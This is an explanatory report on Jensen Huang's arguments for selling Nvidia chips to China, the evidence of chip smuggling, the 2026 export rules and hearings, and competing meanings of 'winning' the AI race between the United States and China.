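Interviewers had seldom pressed Huang on the subject. According to ChinaTalk, he had done more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the export controls began, and almost all the hosts barely mentioned chips or China. Patel said he was undecided about the sales and would play devil's advocate.

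He began with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Anthropic planned to give American companies time to fix their software before anyone else had such a model.

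Patel argued that this order of events depended on compute. By some estimates China had a tenth of America's computing power, so American laboratories reached dangerous capabilities first and could prepare for them. Compute also determines how many copies of a model can run at once, and a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. In his view every additional chip brings China a little closer to these capabilities and lets it use them on a larger scale, though he didn't claim that China would become dangerous at a particular number of chips.

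Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, which China already had in abundance. He argued that China had therefore passed the threshold for the harm Patel feared, and that further sales would make no difference. But Patel had accepted that China could eventually train such a model, and was asking how soon it could do so and how many copies it could run.

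Later events partly supported both Huang and Patel. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly matched it at building cyberattacks. Huang was right that a Chinese company could do this, but the delay was the kind Patel had wanted the controls to produce.

Huang also proposed that American and Chinese researchers should talk and agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk calls this naive and recalls that a truce on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi lasted perhaps three months. Mowshowitz favours talks but asks how anyone would verify such a promise once China had the capability. ChinaTalk also has doubts about the cyber argument. It argues that the first country with a model like Mythos would have only a brief advantage, because armies can take their networks off the internet and a lead in software soon disappears.

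Huang had the most trouble defending his argument about energy. He said that China had enough energy to make up for weaker chips, and that some Chinese data centres were "sitting completely empty, fully powered". If that is true, Chinese companies are short of chips and can immediately use any that Nvidia sells them. Patel made this point during the interview, and Mowshowitz found several people making it afterwards. American companies, by contrast, have had chips that they lacked the electricity to run. An additional H200 may therefore be worth more to China than to an American buyer, which is an argument against selling it to China.

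Huang answered that China could "gang up" older chips. He said that Huawei, as a networking company, knows how to connect them, and that its chips are about as good as Hopper, the Nvidia generation used to train most current models. Huawei's 384-chip machines show that the method works, but it requires many more chips. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, so matching 100,000 B300s would take almost 700,000 of Huawei's chips, or nearly half of its estimated output for 2026. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "A ton. Millions." Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025 is 800,000.

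The ability to combine chips does not justify his policy either, because Chinese companies can combine H200s too. Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C has a third to half the performance of an H200. By that ratio, half a million H200s would match 1 to 1.5 million of Huawei's chips, or two-thirds to all of what Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China and yet make no difference to what China could do. Huang said that without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have". That explains how Nvidia could win customers from Huawei, but not why those customers would have no more compute afterwards. A moment later he conceded that they would have more. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" He thought keeping developers on American technology was worth it. When Patel asked him directly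 to acknowledge a possible harm from sending compute to China, he described the harm of leaving the Chinese market to Huawei.

His best point was that he was asking for limited exports. He said that nobody wanted to ship everything to China, and that the United States should always have the best chips first and the most of them. The January rule is close to that compromise. It protects America's lead in compute as long as buyers obey the conditions and everyone else obeys the ban.

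### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

Huang had long denied that anyone was breaking the ban. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told reporters in May 2025, adding that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks quoted this in a March 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. They cited a Financial Times investigation that estimated China had obtained at least $1 billion worth of advanced AI chips in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls in 2025.

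Prosecutors had just charged three employees of the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to China. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reported the charges and the senators' demand. Another case concerned $160 million in H100 and H200 chips, according to Quartz (2026). These are allegations and cover only the shipments that investigators found.

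The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger estimate. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan lists a server under the country it goes to first, and China lists it under the country that made it. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan therefore records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

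The prices are better evidence than the gap alone, which proves little because such statistics never match and this category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what an AI server costs. Licensed H200s probably cannot explain these servers, because the January rule eased sales only for chips exported from the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate a minimum of about $11 billion for 2026.

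At Huang's price for a rack of B300s, $11 billion would buy about 260,000 chips, which would draw about 0.7 gigawatts. The public figures could therefore account for about half of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must reflect chips from earlier years or rely on the firm's private sources, which outsiders cannot check. If the whole estimate is right and the chips are mostly B300s, they have more than twice the computing performance of all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. A larger share of older chips would lower that ratio.

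Diversion on anything like this scale makes it hard to judge the controls by their results. Chinese models trail American ones by only six to nine months, but Chinese laboratories may have trained them on chips that the controls were supposed to block. If so, the narrow gap does not show how well an enforced ban would work. Smuggling also counts against Huang's claim that China has plenty of chips, since buyers with a good domestic alternative would not need to pay smugglers. But it supports his complaint that the ban costs Nvidia lawful sales while the chips reach China anyway.

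Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, shows how a buyer can appear to comply with export rules. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case, drawing on reporting by the New York Times. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean.

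Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, a month after Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. American rules do not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

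### The rule of November 2026

Huang accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026. He later resigned after a scandal over his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but was reinstated 11 days later, as Trump had urged. During those 11 days, in November, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China. The government had approved the sales, so the halt went further than the law required. The announcement implies that Nvidia had shipped some H200s to China by the autumn, but how many is unclear. The scandal's main effect on policy was to strengthen the case for tighter controls, and officials of both parties now cited Nvidia when arguing for them.

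The Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

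The rule closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed. The January rule set an upper limit for China of 21,000 units per chip, so about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

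Exporters also need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, the market reacted at once: Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, banks froze loans, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

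### Huang's testimony and the bills in Congress

Members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared remarks he repeated his position that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted that national security set limits on sales.

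Huang gave up his position on smuggling two days later, at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, the year he denied there was any evidence of it. Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

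In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote only of his "belief" that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China, or would send them there. That leaves open whether Nvidia should have known about such buyers. He announced a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and described software that helps detect smuggling. He also admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's part in geopolitics clearly enough.

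Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire considers that number the most important fact the hearings could have established, and he found Huang's answers evasive. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

On 5 December McGuire expected Congress to pass two bills and a third measure by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that neither Trump nor Huang's lobbying could undo it quickly. It would not settle the dispute over the older H200 chip.

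The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the chipmaking tools that Chinese factories need for their better chips. According to ChinaTalk, the bill would apply to the whole country instead of named companies, restrict the servicing of machines already there, and give allies a deadline to adopt similar rules. Huang says China will build its own AI chips whatever Washington does, and this bill is the more direct attempt to stop China from doing so.

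## What it means to win an AI race, and who says so

Huang and his critics in Congress all say they want America to win the AI race, but they rarely explain what would count as winning. People in this debate use the word in at least five ways, and in late 2026 the leader depended on which one they meant:

- The most capable model: the United States, by roughly six to nine months.
- The most compute: the United States. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI figures that Croucher cites.
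- The most developers and customers: the United States in chips, China in open-weight models.
- The widest use across the economy: unclear, though Chinese policy aims at this more directly.
- A lasting military lead: neither country has one from AI.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best model was still American, but Kimi came close at a much lower price, and Moonshot promised to release its weights. An American start-up that builds on Kimi adds to China's share of developers while the United States stays ahead on capability. The start-up may also help Nvidia. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, as saying that Chinese companies trained all their frontier models on chips they had smuggled in, used remotely or bought with Trump's permission.

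A week after Huang's remark, two London academics gave opposite answers in *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025), though they barely disagreed about the facts. Slabaugh, who said yes, counted authors at a leading computer vision conference and found that half worked at Chinese institutions and 17% at American ones. He accepted that the United States led in private investment, foundation models and chip design. Starrs, who said no, looked at compute and the market value of companies. He put America's compute at about 100 times China's, far more than the sevenfold gap in Epoch's data, though America leads in both.

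### Huang's own usage

Huang usually uses "winning" to mean gaining developers and markets. In August 2025 he told Fox News that building on the "American tech stack helps America win the AI race", which Wilkins contrasted with the November forecast in *Nvidia CEO Says China Is “Going to Win” the AI Race*. His target of 80% of the world market and his call for "winning developers worldwide" fit the same definition. This definition is convenient for him because an American victory of this kind consists largely of Nvidia's sales.

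He also talks about winning through use. "Whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution," he said at CSIS. In a May 2026 interview, published as the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he said that American technology "has to win across the world at every single layer". But his greatest concern for the United States was that frightened Americans would not use AI, rather than that another country would get it. On the All-In podcast in September, he repeated that the real contest is over who uses AI best, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

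Huang's July 2026 interview sounds like a reversal of his November forecast. Kimi's release had set off a sell-off in Nvidia's shares, and some of Trump's advisers were treating China's progress as an emergency. Huang dismissed the idea of "a race with an endpoint" because both countries would be using AI for a long time. He said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* that there was "no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road."

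The first of these claims goes back to his "infinite race" remark of April 2025. The second is about companies, and it can be true even if China wins in some other sense. China could put AI into more factories and hospitals than the United States while OpenAI and Nvidia stay in business. His complaints to the Financial Times also fit that reading, because cynicism, state rules and electricity prices affect how fast a country builds and adopts AI more than they affect who trains the best model.

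The two statements are compatible if Huang meant in November that China would use AI more widely. That is probably the best reading of the remark, but he has never said he meant this.

Nvidia's needs from Washington had also changed. In November 2025, fear of a strong China helped Huang argue for selling chips there. By July, the same fear was adding support to a campaign against Chinese models, which he thinks increase demand for Nvidia's products. "Free AI should be great for chips," he told Axios. Each statement suited the company at the time, which is a reason not to give either much weight as a forecast.

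### One warning, opposite policies

Americans had been warning about a Chinese victory for years before Huang did. The fear took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the requests that companies and officials have since justified with that fear.

David Sacks and Dario Amodei have taken opposite positions on chip exports. Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to RealClearWorld's *The Real AI Race* (2025). Amodei wants tighter controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. They disagree partly because they define winning differently. Sacks thinks America wins when "the world runs on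 the American technology stack", so every chip sold abroad counts towards that goal. Amodei is worried about who reaches a dangerous capability first, and selling chips to China brings it closer to that capability.

Opponents of state AI laws use the warning too. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Huang's complaint about "50 new regulations" is similar. He also used the comparison with China to ask for power plants. Broadband Breakfast's *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms* (2025) reported his CSIS appearance mainly as a plea for more energy and faster construction.

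Others wanted public money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at almost all mental work. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had a $249 million Pentagon deal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

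Chinese models are the latest target. Hours before Huang's July interview, Bessent said that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Chinese models, have warned that those models threaten America's lead. Huang replied that companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, and that Washington should punish breaches of contract or privacy instead of banning the models.

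Nearly all these speakers stood to gain from what they proposed. Their warning that China might win could still be true, but both sides of the argument over exports have used it, so it evidently cannot settle a policy question by itself.

### Chinese accounts of the race

Chinese officials say they want to lead the world in AI, but they say much less about reaching AGI or superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, mentions neither, according to Transformer. Its most urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the party newspaper People's Daily, China's top planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as Huang does.

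Developers are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have far less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about the method. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Some developers doubt that they can catch up. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years.

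Public documents are weak evidence about a secret programme, because a government that was racing might publish the same ones. Stronger evidence against such a programme is that Beijing has not pooled the country's scarce compute in one project, as a serious state attempt at AGI would require. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with so few advanced chips. If they had more chips, that strategy might begin to make sense, and Beijing might then pool its compute.

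### The danger of believing in a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has studied talk of an AI race since before it was common in Washington. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that both the race and the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

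He made the point more sharply in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story, a contest for global dominance. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Many people who talk about a Chinese threat would profit from the policies they recommend.

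His argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Suppose China is not racing, but American officials believe it is, so they relax safety rules and keep research secret. Chinese officials see this, conclude that America is trying to dominate China, and speed up, which makes the American belief true. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think China could be drawn into a race this way. They add that a race leaves less time to work out how to control superintelligence, and that the least careful competitor may develop it first. They also quote a 2025 warning that officials afraid of falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Wang, who had bought the advertisement about winning the AI war, wrote that warning with two others.

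There is some evidence, though only from one person's account, that the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted is already happening. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

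In September 2026, the heads of the two largest American AI developers called for more caution. Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman agreed the same day. Trump played down the idea, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America was leading China and would stay ahead. Huang told the All-In hosts that the talk of human extinction was made up and had no scientific basis.

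### Why a lead might still matter

The strongest reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a lead can matter even if China is not racing. A company that follows six months behind will reach every dangerous capability six months later, and its government may use that capability even if it never set out to win. *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026) lists what American lawmakers fear, including better Chinese surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, none of which requires superintelligence.

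Croucher argues that a lead is also becoming more valuable, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. If that continued while a rival kept to the old pace, Anthropic would gain almost eleven months on the rival every year. Automated researchers need chips, so the country with more compute would pull further ahead. But progress on public benchmarks has not clearly accelerated yet, and rivals can copy some of the gains through distillation.

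The value of a lead also depends on its size. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy if China's systems stayed nearly as good. A Lowy Institute commentator expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely, and recalls that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. These are good objections to racing for permanent supremacy, but weaker objections to racing for a few months' head start.

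Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead gives a country "room to maneuver", because it can give up part of that lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment. A country level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. Aschenbrenner soon also had a financial stake in the argument, through a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of that.

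One company, though, Anthropic, was able to hold back Mythos Preview because no Chinese model yet matched it. In the July interview, Huang said that Mythos should be available to everyone. "Holding Anthropic back is not in the benefit of the United States," he told Axios.
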